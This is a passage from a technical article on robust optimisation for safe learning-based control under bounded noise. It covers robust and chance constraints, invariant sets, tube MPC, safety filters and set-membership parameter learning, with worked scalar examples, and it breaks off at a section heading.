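# Robust optimisation for safe learning-based control from the first time step under bounded noise

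## The control problem and two ways to state a safety requirement

Learning-based control uses measured data to build or improve a controller, a rule that maps the state of a physical system (such as a drone's position and speed) to an input (such as the thrust of its motors). Most such systems have safety limits. For example, a drone must avoid obstacles, and a chemical reactor must stay below a certain temperature. One way to respect these limits under uncertainty is robust optimisation, which looks for a decision that satisfies the constraints for every value the uncertain quantities could take within a stated set. It needs no probabilities. The main alternative is the chance constraint, which permits a violation with some small, stated probability. The choice matters most at the start of operation, when the controller has little or no data from which to estimate a probability.

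### What the controller does not know

Time runs in steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and the system follows

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the input and $w$ the noise, or disturbance. The safety limits require $x(t)$ to stay in a set $X$ and $u(t)$ in a set $U$. The noise is bounded if $w(t)$ always lies in a known set $W$ of finite extent, with nothing further assumed about its probabilities. The noise bound is the assumed largest size of $w$. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form in which the noise can enter $f$ in any way and the sensors add errors, but the simpler form, with an exactly measured state, is enough for the main ideas.

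Much of the field learns offline, collecting data before running the controller, which is easier than learning while controlling. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) study a system with unknown dynamics that must meet its constraints at all times during a single run, without resets. In their drone example, the range of possible trajectories is wide at first, so the drone plans cautiously. As data come in, the range narrows and the flight path approaches the one a controller with perfect knowledge would take.

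Three things in the equation may be unknown, and data helps with each to a different extent. The controller must choose $u(t)$ before the current disturbance $w(t)$ arrives, and if disturbances are independent from step to step, no amount of past data reveals the next one. The distribution of the disturbance is fixed, so estimates of it improve with more samples, but at $t = 0$ there are none. The dynamics $f$ are also fixed, but errors in modelling them do not behave like independent noise. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot carrying a payload of unknown mass. The mass is the same at every step, so the prediction errors it causes are correlated along the whole trajectory, and an analysis that treats them as independent noise can get the risk wrong.

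A method can bound one of these unknowns and treat another statistically. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, assume a Gaussian disturbance with unknown mean and covariance and estimate both while the controller is running. Their guarantee holds with a probability that the designer can set as high as desired, provided the controller's optimisation problem has a solution. Prajapat and colleagues assume bounded noise, but their guarantee is also probabilistic because they describe the dynamics by a confidence region, a set computed from data that contains the true dynamics with a stated probability. A worst-case guarantee requires a set of models that is certain to contain the true dynamics, as well as bounded noise.

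### Robust constraints and chance constraints

Let $F_t$ be the set of models that the controller still considers possible at time $t$. A robust constraint on the next state is

$$f(x(t), u(t)) + w \in X \quad \text{for every } w \in W \text{ and every } f \in F_t.$$

The controller must choose one input that works for every disturbance in $W$ and every model remaining in $F_t$. Learning does not change $W$, but it shrinks $F_t$, which can add acceptable inputs and never removes any. The initial set $F_0$ must come from prior knowledge because it is needed before there are any data.

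A chance constraint replaces "every" with "nearly every", weighted by probability:

$$\Pr\big(x(t+1) \in X \mid x(t)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of violation. To check it, the controller needs the distribution of $w$, or at least a family of distributions that includes the true one. A chance constraint that must hold for every member of such a family is a distributionally robust constraint.

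Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski point out in *Robust Optimization* that a distributionally robust constraint reduces to a robust one when the family contains all distributions on $W$. That family includes distributions that put all their weight on a single disturbance. If a disturbance breaks the constraint, the violation has probability one under the corresponding distribution, which exceeds any $\delta$ below one. The constraint must therefore hold for every disturbance in $W$, regardless of $\delta$.

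According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, chance constraints are less conservative than robust constraints if the uncertain data are random, the designer can identify the distribution or a narrow family around it, and a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable to those who bear the risk. Their example for the last condition is a pension fund. Each person has only one pension, so they cannot rely on the law of large numbers as someone who plays a weekly lottery hundreds of times can. For a controller at its first step, the hardest condition to meet is identifying the distribution, since a general distribution in several dimensions can take an unrealistic number of observations to identify. The basic formulation of robust optimisation, however, gives guarantees only for disturbances inside $W$.

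### The safety margin for one linear constraint

A robust constraint is a list of infinitely many conditions, one for each $w$ in $W$. For linear constraints the list collapses to a single inequality. Take known linear dynamics $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)$ and one limit $b \cdot x(t+1) \le h$, where $b$ is a fixed vector and $h$ a number. Write $z = Ax(t) + Bu(t)$ for the predicted next state without noise. The requirement is

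$$b \cdot z + b \cdot w \le h \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

The term $b \cdot z$ is the same in every one of these inequalities. If the inequality with the largest $b \cdot w$ holds, all the others hold too, so the whole list is equivalent to

$$b \cdot z \le h - m, \qquad m = \max_{w \in W} b \cdot w.$$

The safety margin $m$ is the distance by which the constraint tightens to allow for uncertainty. This step is exact, so any conservatism comes from the choice of $W$.

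Suppose $W$ is a box, with each component limited separately by $|w_i| \le r_i$. Then $b \cdot w = \sum_i b_i w_i$, and no term can exceed $|b_i| r_i$. All the terms reach their maxima together when each $w_i$ has size $r_i$ and the same sign as $b_i$, which is a corner of the box. Hence

$$m_{\text{box}} = \sum_i |b_i|\, r_i .$$

Now let $W$ be an ellipsoid, the image of a ball: $w = Lv$ with $\|v\|_2 \le \Omega$, where the matrix $L$ sets the shape and $\Omega$ the size. Then $b \cdot w = (L^{\top} b) \cdot v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most $\Omega \|L^{\top} b\|_2$, with equality when $v$ has length $\Omega$ and points along $L^{\top} b$. So

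$$m_{\text{ell}} = \Omega\, \|L^{\top} b\|_2 .$$

With $b = (3, 4)$, a box with $r_1 = r_2 = 1$ gives a margin of 7. The unit ball inside it gives a margin of 5 because it leaves out the box's corners, where both components take their worst values at once.

Ben-Tal and colleagues derive both formulas in a wider setting, where the uncertain quantities may also multiply the decision. They also show that the reduction works for any convex uncertainty set with a suitable explicit description, and that for a polyhedron it gives a modest number of ordinary linear inequalities. The linearity of the constraint is important because, with a limit on a sum of absolute values, even checking one candidate decision against every perturbation in a box can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

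Without a margin, small errors in the data can cause large constraint violations. The same book examines PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables from a standard test library, and perturbs the inexact coefficients of one constraint by at most 0.1%. In the worst case, the original optimal solution violates the constraint by about 450% of its right-hand side. Random perturbations of the same size cause a violation half the time, with an average violation of 125%. Robust solutions fixed this problem across the library while worsening the objective by less than 1%. Those are static planning problems, though, and a controller that faces new noise at every step may have to give up considerably more performance.

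### A one-dimensional example

A system with a single state makes the conditions concrete:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t), \qquad |x| \le 12, \quad |u| \le 3, \quad |w| \le 1.$$

Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20% per step, so the controller has to act, but its input is limited. The box formula gives a margin of 1 on each side, so the robust constraint on the next state is $|1.2x + u| \le 11$. At $x = 10$ this requires $12 + u \le 11$, which, together with the input limit, means the input must lie between $-3$ and $-1$. If the noise were known to be uniform on its interval, a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.05$ would reduce the margin at that state from 1 to 0.9.

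Uncertainty about the dynamics adds a second term to the margin. Suppose the growth factor is known only to lie between 1.1 and 1.3. The largest possible next state would then be $1.2x + u + 0.1|x| + 1$, so the margin would be $1 + 0.1|x|$, which is 2 at $x = 10$. If data narrowed the factor to within 0.02 of 1.2, the margin at the same state would fall to 1.2. More data would not reduce the noise term, which stays at 1.

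### One step, a finite run, and all time

The chance constraint above concerns only the next state. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish such stagewise constraints from joint ones, which cover a whole path:

$$\Pr\big(x(t) \in X \text{ for } t = 1, \dots, N\big) \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad \Pr\big(x(t) \in X \text{ for all } t \ge 1\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

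If each step carries an independent 1% risk of violation, the probability of at least one violation in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The usual fix is to limit the risk at each step to $\delta/N$. This keeps the probability of any violation over $N$ steps to at most $\delta$, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). A 1% limit over 100 steps therefore requires a 0.01% limit at each step. This can be needlessly strict, especially when violations tend to cluster, and an equal split doesn't work for an endless run because each step's limit goes to zero. Lew and colleagues avoid splitting the risk by planning against every parameter in a confidence region that holds for the whole run, which gives them a joint guarantee even when the length of the task isn't known in advance.

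Robust constraints need no such budget, because if no disturbance in $W$ can cause a violation at any individual step, none can cause one over the whole run. However, as Schoellig and colleagues note in general terms, a system can satisfy its constraints now and still be in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. In the one-dimensional example, the strongest braking at $x = 11.5$, $u = -3$, brings the predicted next state to 10.8, inside the limit of 11, so the next step is safe. But $w = 1$ would carry the state to 11.8. From there, the same braking gives a prediction of 11.16, and another disturbance of size 1 would push the state to 12.16. Safety for all time requires the controller to keep the system in a robust control invariant set, a set of states from which it can always continue to satisfy the constraints. Lew and colleagues assume that the system starts in one.

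It also matters whether later inputs may respond to earlier disturbances, because a good part of the apparent pessimism of worst-case planning comes from ignoring this feedback. If the controller fixed its whole input sequence in advance, deviations would compound, and after seven steps the possible states would spread over $1 + 1.2 + \dots + 1.2^6 \approx 12.9$ on either side of the prediction. That is wider than the permitted region, so no fixed seven-step plan is robustly safe from any starting state. A controller that measures the state at each step and, near zero, applies $u = -1.2x$ cancels the old deviation, leaving only the newest disturbance. Nemirovski's *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* reports the same effect in 768 simulated inventory problems with uncertain demand. Fixed plans matched the best possible worst-case cost in 38% of them and had no feasible solution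 in 15%, while orders that depended linearly on past demand matched the best cost every time.

### Why unbounded noise rules out certainty

Gaussian noise has unbounded support, so it has some chance of exceeding any value, however large. If the noise in the example were zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of bounded, the chance that the next state lies outside $\pm 12$ would be at least the chance that $|w|$ exceeds 12, whatever input the controller picks. This is because the probability of landing outside is smallest when the next state's distribution is centred on zero. With $\sigma = 4$, this lower bound is about 0.27% per step, which makes a violation within 1,000 steps at least 93% likely under any controller. With $\sigma = 1$, the bound is around $4 \times 10^{-33}$, which is too small to matter to an engineer. But because the bound is constant and above zero,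 a violation is still certain over an endless run.

The problem also affects the design of the controller. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and then plans again. It depends on recursive feasibility, which means that if its optimisation problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene, 2025) argues that under unbounded noise some relaxation of the constraints is in general unavoidable, since a large enough disturbance can move the state to where no plan satisfies them. When this happens, some earlier methods plan from the predicted state instead of the measured one. Fiacchini and colleagues compare this to driving on a punctured tyre because a puncture was unlikely at departure. Their controller enlarges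 the constraint set by a factor that is penalised in the cost function. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) instead limits a discounted sum of violation probabilities, and lets that limit change over time so that the problem stays solvable.

Cordiano and colleagues show that a joint chance constraint can hold over an infinite horizon under unbounded noise if the noise's effect dies away, either because the noise scales with a shrinking state or because its variance decays. Suppose the expected squared size of the state is at most $c\rho^t\|x(0)\|^2$ with $\rho < 1$, and leaving $X$ requires a squared size of at least $a$. Markov's inequality bounds the risk at step $t$ by $c\rho^t\|x(0)\|^2/a$, and the sum over all steps is at most $c\|x(0)\|^2/(a(1-\rho))$. If this is at most $\delta$, the chance constraint holds for all time. But $\delta$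 must be positive, so this does not guarantee zero violations.

Researchers disagree about whether real noise is bounded. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) defends the assumption for safety-critical work on the ground that wind gusts on aircraft and heat exchange in buildings are bounded in practice. Fiacchini and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many practical situations. The physical argument seems sound, since no gust is infinitely strong, but it does not establish how large the bound should be. In the example, every unit added to the noise bound for safety adds a unit to the margin.

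### Where the two traditions came from

Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) introduced chance constraints in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* to schedule heating oil production under uncertain weather and demand. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, then set out the method for planning over time more generally. A later retrospective by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recounts that the first model for the client, Standard Oil of New Jersey, was a worst-case one, a game against nature. The modellers dropped it partly because "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed a poor description of the weather, and partly because no plan could cover every case. Company policy was to meet all demand, but some possible winters would have called for more oil than the company could supply, and this had already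 happened several times. The modellers therefore looked for a rule that would hold almost always.

Control methods for bounded disturbances started from applications where meeting a requirement almost always was not enough. According to *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), Hans Witsenhausen introduced minimax control, which optimises against the worst case, in his doctoral thesis. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) assumed only that the disturbances lay in given bounded sets, and required the controller to handle the worst disturbance that could follow each of its actions. They first asked when a controller can force the final state into a target set, and then when it can keep the entire trajectory inside a "target tube", which is the robust constraint at every step of a finite run. They had in mind chemical processes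 and spacecraft re-entry, where a set of possible disturbances may be easier to obtain than a distribution, or where the tolerances must be met with certainty.

Robust optimisation as a branch of mathematical programming has a separate origin. Ben-Tal and colleagues trace it to a 1973 paper by Allen Soyster on linear programs, and count only two more publications in the following two decades. Around 1997 several groups, including Ben-Tal and colleagues, independently took it up again.

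## Worst-case proofs when the dynamics are known

When the dynamics are known exactly, the next disturbance is the only unknown. A short proof by induction then establishes safety from the first step onwards. The proof assumes that the noise stays within its bound and that safety is possible from the starting state.

### The induction proof

Let $C$ be a robust control invariant set inside $X$. For every $x$ in $C$ there is then an input $u \in U$ with

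$$f(x,u) + w \in C \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

Suppose $x(0)$ is in $C$ and the controller always picks such an input. If $x(t)$ is in $C$, then so is $x(t+1)$, whichever disturbance occurs. By induction, every later state is in $C$, and therefore in $X$.

This argument doesn't depend on a sample size, so it holds from $t = 0$. It also doesn't assume a distribution or independence, so the disturbances may be correlated, drift over time, or respond to the input the controller has just chosen, as long as each lies in $W$.

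*Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) extends target tubes from a finite to an infinite time horizon. It also shows that the largest invariant set inside $X$ contains exactly the states from which some controller can guarantee staying in $X$ forever. From any other state, every controller fails against some sequence of permitted disturbances. If a time-varying control rule can keep the state in $X$ forever, a fixed one can too.

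### The invariant set in the one-dimensional example

The running example is $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$ with $|x| \le 12$, $|u| \le 3$ and $|w| \le 1$. Consider the symmetric set $|x| \le r$. The hardest state to handle is the edge, $x = r$, where the best the controller can do is brake fully with $u = -3$. The worst disturbance then adds 1, so the set can be invariant only if

$$1.2r - 3 + 1 \le r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r \le 10.$$

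The condition holds with equality at $r = 10$, and every state nearer to zero is easier to handle, so the set $|x| \le 10$ is invariant.

States between 10 and 12 satisfy the safety limit but are not safe in the worst case. From $x = 10 + d$, full braking and the worst noise lead to $10 + 1.2d$, so the excess over 10 grows by 20% per step. Starting from $x = 11$, the next states are 11.2, 11.44, 11.73 and 12.07, the last of which is outside the limit. A controller that checked only the next state would find a permitted input at 11, 11.2 and 11.44, but at 11.73 no input could guarantee that the next state stays within the limit. The violation requires four bad disturbances in a row, and without noise, full braking would bring the state from 11 to 10.2 and then to 9.24. A robust constraint still excludes $x = 11$, because it must hold for every disturbance sequence within the noise bound.

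Bertsekas's general procedure for finding the largest invariant set starts with all of $X$, keeps only the states from which some input guarantees that the next state is still in the set, and repeats this on the smaller set. In the example, each round replaces $r$ by $(r+2)/1.2$, which gives 12, 11.67, 11.39, 11.16, 10.96 and so on towards 10. The state $x = 11$ stays in the set for three rounds and is removed in the fourth, which matches the trajectory above. The procedure never reaches 10 exactly, so stopping early leaves some unsafe states in the set. For continuous dynamics and closed, bounded sets like these, the limit is the largest invariant set. Bertsekas gives an example without such conditions in which the limit contains states that are safe for any finite number of steps but not forever.

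The noise bound has a larger effect here than in the one-step margin. With $|w| \le \bar w$, the same calculation gives $r = \min(15 - 5\bar w, 12)$. If $\bar w$ is 0.6 or less, the whole permitted region is invariant. Beyond that, each 0.1 added to the noise bound reduces the radius of the safe set by 0.5. Above 2.5 there is no invariant set, because the noise can push the state out of any set that the input is strong enough to hold.

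The calculation becomes much harder in several dimensions. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, give two methods for approximating the largest set. The first approximates it from outside as closely as desired, if the user tolerates an arbitrarily small constraint violation, and the second approximates it from inside. For nonlinear systems, reachability methods compute the set on a grid over the state space, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

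### Tube MPC

Tube MPC avoids computing the large invariant set by planning a path to a small one. It bounds the effect of all disturbance sequences at once, and does most of this computation before the controller starts. Imposing the constraints separately for each extreme disturbance sequence would be more direct, but Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl explain in the second edition of *Model Predictive Control* why this is impractical. If $W$ is a box with four corners, ten steps already give $4^{10}$ sequences, or about a million.

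For linear dynamics $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)$, the controller plans a nominal path, meaning the path the system would follow without noise:

$$z_{i+1} = Az_i + Bv_i.$$

It does not apply the planned input $v_i$ unchanged. It adds a correction proportional to the error $e = x - z$ between the real and nominal states, so that $u = v + Ke$ for a fixed matrix $K$. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

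$$e(t+1) = (A + BK)\,e(t) + w(t).$$

This equation does not contain the plan, so the designer can bound the error in advance. If $K$ makes $A + BK$ stable, there is a bounded set $S$ such that an error in $S$ stays there whatever the disturbance. The real state then always lies in a copy of $S$ centred on the nominal state, and the sequence of these copies is the tube.

The nominal path has to leave room for the error. The controller tightens the state constraint to $X \ominus S$, the set of all points $z$ for which $z + e$ is in $X$ for every $e$ in $S$. It tightens the input constraint in the same way to $U \ominus KS$, because the correction $Ke$ uses up part of the available input. Finally, the path must end in a terminal set $Z_f$, where some input within the tightened limits can keep the nominal state indefinitely. At every step the controller searches for a path that satisfies

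$$x(t) - z_0 \in S, \qquad z_i \in X \ominus S, \qquad v_i \in U \ominus KS, \qquad z_N \in Z_f .$$

To prove recursive feasibility, suppose this problem has a solution at time $t$, with nominal states $z_0, \dots, z_N$ and inputs $v_0, \dots, v_{N-1}$. The controller applies $v_0 + K(x(t) - z_0)$. The new error relative to $z_1$ is $(A+BK)(x(t) - z_0) + w(t)$, which lies in $S$ by the choice of $S$. The controller can therefore start its next plan at $z_1$, reuse $v_1, \dots, v_{N-1}$, and append one more input that keeps the nominal state in $Z_f$. This shifted plan meets every constraint, so the next problem also has a solution, and by induction so do all later ones. The optimiser can still return a better plan, since the proof only requires that a feasible one exists. The system stays safe because the real state is always the sum of a point in $X \ominus S$ and an error in $S$, and therefore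 lies in $X$.

In the running example, $K = -1.2$ cancels the old error, so $S$ is the interval from $-1$ to 1. The correction needs up to 1.2 units of input. The plan must therefore satisfy $|z| \le 11$ and $|v| \le 1.8$. At $x = 8$ the controller might choose $z_0 = 7$ and $v_0 = -1.8$. The applied input is then $-1.8 - 1.2 = -3$, the nominal state moves to 6.6, and the real state ends up between 5.6 and 7.6.

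The simplest terminal set is the single point $z = 0$. With a horizon of 5 steps, the first problem then has a solution for $|x| \le 6.38$. This bound rises to 8.55 with 10 steps and 9.77 with 20. With the larger terminal set $|z| \le 9$, the problem has a solution for all $|x| \le 10$ at any horizon. The tube therefore does not reduce the range of feasible states in this example, but in general it can, because the fixed correction rule and the fixed shape of $S$ restrict what the controller can plan.

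Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, reduce this loss by replacing the linear correction with a piecewise linear one, chosen to make the error set small. Their controller still solves an ordinary quadratic program at each step, only slightly larger than the one in MPC without noise. They also show that the state converges exponentially to the error set around the origin, though it cannot converge to the origin itself because the noise never stops.

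Proofs outside this setting need heavier assumptions. If sensors do not measure the state exactly, the initial estimation error must also lie within a known set. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) notes that this error is unknown in practice and that assuming a bound on it is standard. In a nonlinear system, the linearised dynamics change along the planned path, so the linear proof does not apply directly. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves recursive feasibility here using a terminal set that is invariant under both the noise and the bounded model errors. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) uses a similar induction to cover every uncertainty within the stated bound, provided the first problem has a solution.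 However, if the theorem's worst-case input exceeds what the actuator can deliver, the user has to check separately that the actuator never saturates.

### Why planning with feedback is less conservative

The correction $Ke$ matters even though MPC measures the state and replans at every step, because a plan that leaves out this future feedback must meet stricter conditions than safety requires. Over two steps without feedback, a single pair of inputs $u_0, u_1$ must work for every pair of disturbances $w_0, w_1$. With feedback, a single $u_0$ must still work for every $w_0$, but $u_1$ can depend on $w_0$. A fixed sequence is a feedback plan whose inputs don't depend on the measurements, so optimising over all feedback plans can never give a worse result than optimising over fixed sequences.

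Messerer (2025), in *Robust Dynamic Optimization*, illustrates this with a car taking a corner. A plan that ignores noise cuts the corner so tightly that the real car would often crash. If the planner allows for noise but not for later steering, the range of possible positions widens and the car has to stay far from the corner. Including later steering narrows the range and makes the forecast more realistic, because the car will in fact steer.

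In the running example, no fixed seven-step plan is robustly safe, as the first section showed. With six steps the spread is 9.93, and a fixed plan exists from every state in the invariant set $|x| \le 10$, even if all possible final states must lie in that set. Looking one step further ahead thus makes the problem unsolvable, although the system is no less safe. With the tube, the spread stays at 1 for any horizon, and looking further ahead only helps.

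The choice of $K$ affects the size of the tube. Rawlings and colleagues illustrate this with the system $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$, where $|w| \le 1$. The error can grow without limit if there is no feedback, but stays within 2 when $K = -1/2$. Optimising over arbitrary feedback rules would be less conservative still, but it usually takes too much computation, so practical methods use a simple family of rules.

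### Safety filters for learned controllers

The induction proof leaves the controller free to choose any input that keeps the next state in $C$. A safety filter hands this freedom to a learner. The learner, which may be a neural network trained by trial and error, proposes an input $u_{\text{des}}$, and the filter applies the solution of

$$\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,u) + w \in C \ \text{ for every } w \in W.$$

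If the proposal is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest safe input.

In the running example the constraint is $|1.2x + u| \le 9$. At $x = 8$ this requires $u \le -0.6$, so the filter leaves a proposal of $-1$ unchanged and replaces a proposal of $+2$ with $-0.6$. For $|x| \le 5$ every permitted input is safe and the filter never changes the proposal. At $x = 10$ only full braking, $u = -3$, satisfies the constraint. The one-step constraint from the first section would have accepted any input between $-3$ and $-1$ at this state, but with $u = -1$ and the worst noise the state would reach 12, where a violation could follow even under full braking.

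The learner's errors cannot break this guarantee because $u_{\text{des}}$ appears only in the objective. The constraint depends on the known dynamics, the noise bound and the current state, and every state in an invariant set has an input that satisfies it. A badly trained learner changes which safe input the filter picks, but the induction holds for any safe input. Such a learner can still make the system useless. If it always proposes $u = +3$, the filtered system climbs towards the edge and then stays between 8 and 10 forever.

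Schoellig and colleagues describe another filter, the control barrier function, which also limits how fast the state may approach the edge of the invariant set. For example, if $b(x) = 10 - |x|$ is the distance to that edge, the filter can require that no disturbance reduce $b$ by more than half in one step. At $x = 5$ this caps the input at 0.5, while the plain filter would allow 3. The system slows down earlier, but the filter also intervenes more often.

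When $C$ is too hard to compute, a predictive safety filter searches for a backup plan that begins with the learner's input and ends in a small terminal set. If no such plan exists, the filter changes the input as little as needed to make one possible. Under bounded noise, the filter is essentially tube MPC with the objective of staying close to the learner's input, and the same proof of recursive feasibility applies. It therefore needs a valid noise bound and an optimisation problem that is solvable at the first time step. Filters that use an estimated noise covariance replace this guarantee with a statistical one.

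### Online control against adversarial noise

A filter guarantees safety but not good performance. Work on online control adds a bound on regret, which is the controller's total cost minus that of a benchmark with hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, the average regret per step goes to zero.

Zhou and Tzoumas (2023), in *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Linear Dynamical Systems*, allow an adversary to choose each disturbance within the noise bound. Their controller, Safe-OGD, uses a feedback rule $u = -K_t x$. After each step it computes the disturbance from the observed state and moves $K_t$ in the direction that would have lowered the cost. It then replaces the result with the nearest matrix that satisfies the robust constraint for the next state. Regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\,(1 + C_T + S_T)$, where $C_T$ measures how much the best choice of $K_t$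 varies over the run and $S_T$ measures how much changes in the safe set shift the controller's choice. The bound therefore guarantees that average regret vanishes only if $C_T + S_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

The result is weaker than "zero constraint violation with bounded regret" suggests. Zhou and Tzoumas assume that the set of safe matrices is never empty, but their safety condition covers only the next step. The trajectory from $x = 11$ shows how such a set can be non-empty for several steps and then become empty. Their regret benchmark is also weak. At each step it starts from the state the controller has actually reached, so the regret does not include losses caused by having steered the system into a worse region earlier.

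*Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints* (Li, Das and Li, 2021) proves that safe choices always exist, but under stronger assumptions about the start. Its algorithm, Online Gradient Descent with Buffer Zones (OGD-BZ), starts at $x(0) = 0$ and requires some linear feedback rule that satisfies all constraints with a margin. In the running example, $u = -1.2x$ meets this requirement, since from zero it keeps the state within 1 and the input within 1.2.

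OGD-BZ combines a fixed stabilising feedback with a weighted sum of the last $H$ disturbances, and it learns the weights $M$. If the weights stay constant, and apart from a small remainder due to older disturbances, the state is a linear function of recent disturbances. The box formula for the safety margin then turns each state limit into a constraint on the weights:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{2H} \|D_i^{\top}\Phi_k(M)\|_1\, \bar w \;\le\; d_i - \epsilon .$$

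Here $D_i^{\top}x \le d_i$ is the original limit, $\bar w$ bounds each component of the noise, and $\Phi_k(M)$ describes how a disturbance from $k$ steps ago affects the state. The buffer $\epsilon$ covers two approximation errors. The first is the remainder from older disturbances, which shrinks almost exponentially as $H$ grows. The second arises because the weights change while the system is running, and it is proportional to the size of the learning steps. If $\epsilon$ is at least the sum of the two errors, the constraints hold for every disturbance within the bound, but if $\epsilon$ is too large, no weights satisfy the tightened constraints.

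A larger buffer also worsens performance, because the regret bound contains a term proportional to $\epsilon T$. Li and colleagues address this by letting $H$ grow like $\log T$ and shrinking both the learning steps and the buffer roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Regret relative to the best safe linear feedback rule then grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so a run four times as long has about half the average regret per step. This benchmark is stricter than the one for Safe-OGD because it follows its own trajectory from the start. The safety theorem assumes only the noise bound. The regret theorem also assumes independent, identically distributed disturbances, although Li and colleagues state that it extends to adversarial ones.

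In simulation, the algorithm had to keep a room between 22 and 26 °C while it was 30 °C outside. Over 1,000 trials with random noise, a buffer of 0.4 kept the temperature further from its limits than a buffer of 0.04, but with higher regret. With the smaller buffer, the temperature still stayed within its limits and average regret quickly fell towards zero.

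## Worst-case proofs while the dynamics are being learned

The induction proofs for known dynamics still work for unknown dynamics if the controller keeps a set of models that is certain to contain the true one and never grows. Set-membership estimation builds such a set by keeping exactly those model parameters that are consistent with all the data and the noise bound. The initial set must be small enough for a safe first input to exist.

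### How an observation rules out models

Take a linear system whose matrices depend on an unknown, constant parameter vector $\theta^*$:

$$x(t+1) = A(\theta^*)x(t) + B(\theta^*)u(t) + w(t), \qquad w(t) \in W.$$

Once the controller has measured $x(t+1)$, every candidate $\theta$ implies a particular value of the disturbance, $x(t+1) - A(\theta)x(t) - B(\theta)u(t)$. If this value lies outside $W$, the candidate is wrong. The parameter set therefore shrinks to

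$$\Theta_{t+1} = \{\theta \in \Theta_t : x(t+1) - A(\theta)x(t) - B(\theta)u(t) \in W\}.$$

The disturbance implied by the true parameter $\theta^*$ is the one that actually occurred, which lies in $W$ by assumption. So if $\theta^*$ is in $\Theta_0$, no observation ever removes it. The sets are also nested, $\Theta_{t+1} \subseteq \Theta_t$, because an update only removes parameters. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2019) proves both properties for matrices that depend linearly on $\theta$, apart from a known constant term.

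A new scalar example shows the size of the effect:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t), \qquad 0.8 \le a \le 1.2, \qquad |w| \le 1.$$

Suppose the controller observes $x = 5$, $u = 0$ and a next state of 6.5. The disturbance was then $6.5 - 5a$, which has size at most 1 only if $a$ lies between 1.1 and 1.5. Combined with the initial range, this leaves $1.1 \le a \le 1.2$. Before the observation, the midpoint prediction at $x = 5$ was 5, with a margin of $0.2 \times 5 + 1 = 2$. Afterwards the prediction is 5.75, with a margin of $0.05 \times 5 + 1 = 1.25$.

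A smaller margin does not always give the controller a wider choice of inputs. The range of possible next states from $x = 5$ has narrowed from between 3 and 7 to between 4.5 and 7, but its upper end is unchanged because $a = 1.2$ is still possible. With a limit of $x \le 6$, the controller must still apply $u \le -1$. If the observed next state had been 3.5 instead, $a$ would lie between 0.8 and 0.9, and any input up to 0.5 would keep the next state within the limit.

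How much an observation narrows the range of possible values for $a$ depends on the state $x$ at the time, because one observation confines $a$ to an interval of width $2/|x|$. At $x = 5$ the width is 0.4, the same as the initial range, so almost any outcome rules out some values. At $x = 0.5$ the width is 4, ten times the initial range. If the noise were uniform, an observation there would have a 90% chance of ruling out nothing.

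### Keeping the parameter set simple

The exact set can eventually take a lot of memory to store. In *Adaptive model predictive control with exploring property for constrained linear systems* (Tanaskovic, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013), each measured output adds two half-space constraints to the set, so the number of faces can keep growing.

Lu and colleagues fix the directions of the faces in advance. After each observation, they move every face inwards as far as the data allow, which takes one linear program per face. The resulting set contains the exact set, and therefore $\theta^*$, but it may retain parameters inconsistent with the data.

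*Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (Köhler, Andina and colleagues, 2019) uses a cube to bound the unknown parameters. The algorithm first computes the smallest box around the parameter values still consistent with the data, using two linear programs per parameter, and then takes a cube whose sides equal the box's longest side. Several cubes of that size can contain the box, and some extend outside the previous cube, so the algorithm shifts the new cube inside the old one to keep the sets nested. The least-known parameter therefore sets the cube's width for all the others. A box with freely varying sides could be less conservative without taking more computation, but the paper's safety proof does not cover it.

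### Robust adaptive MPC

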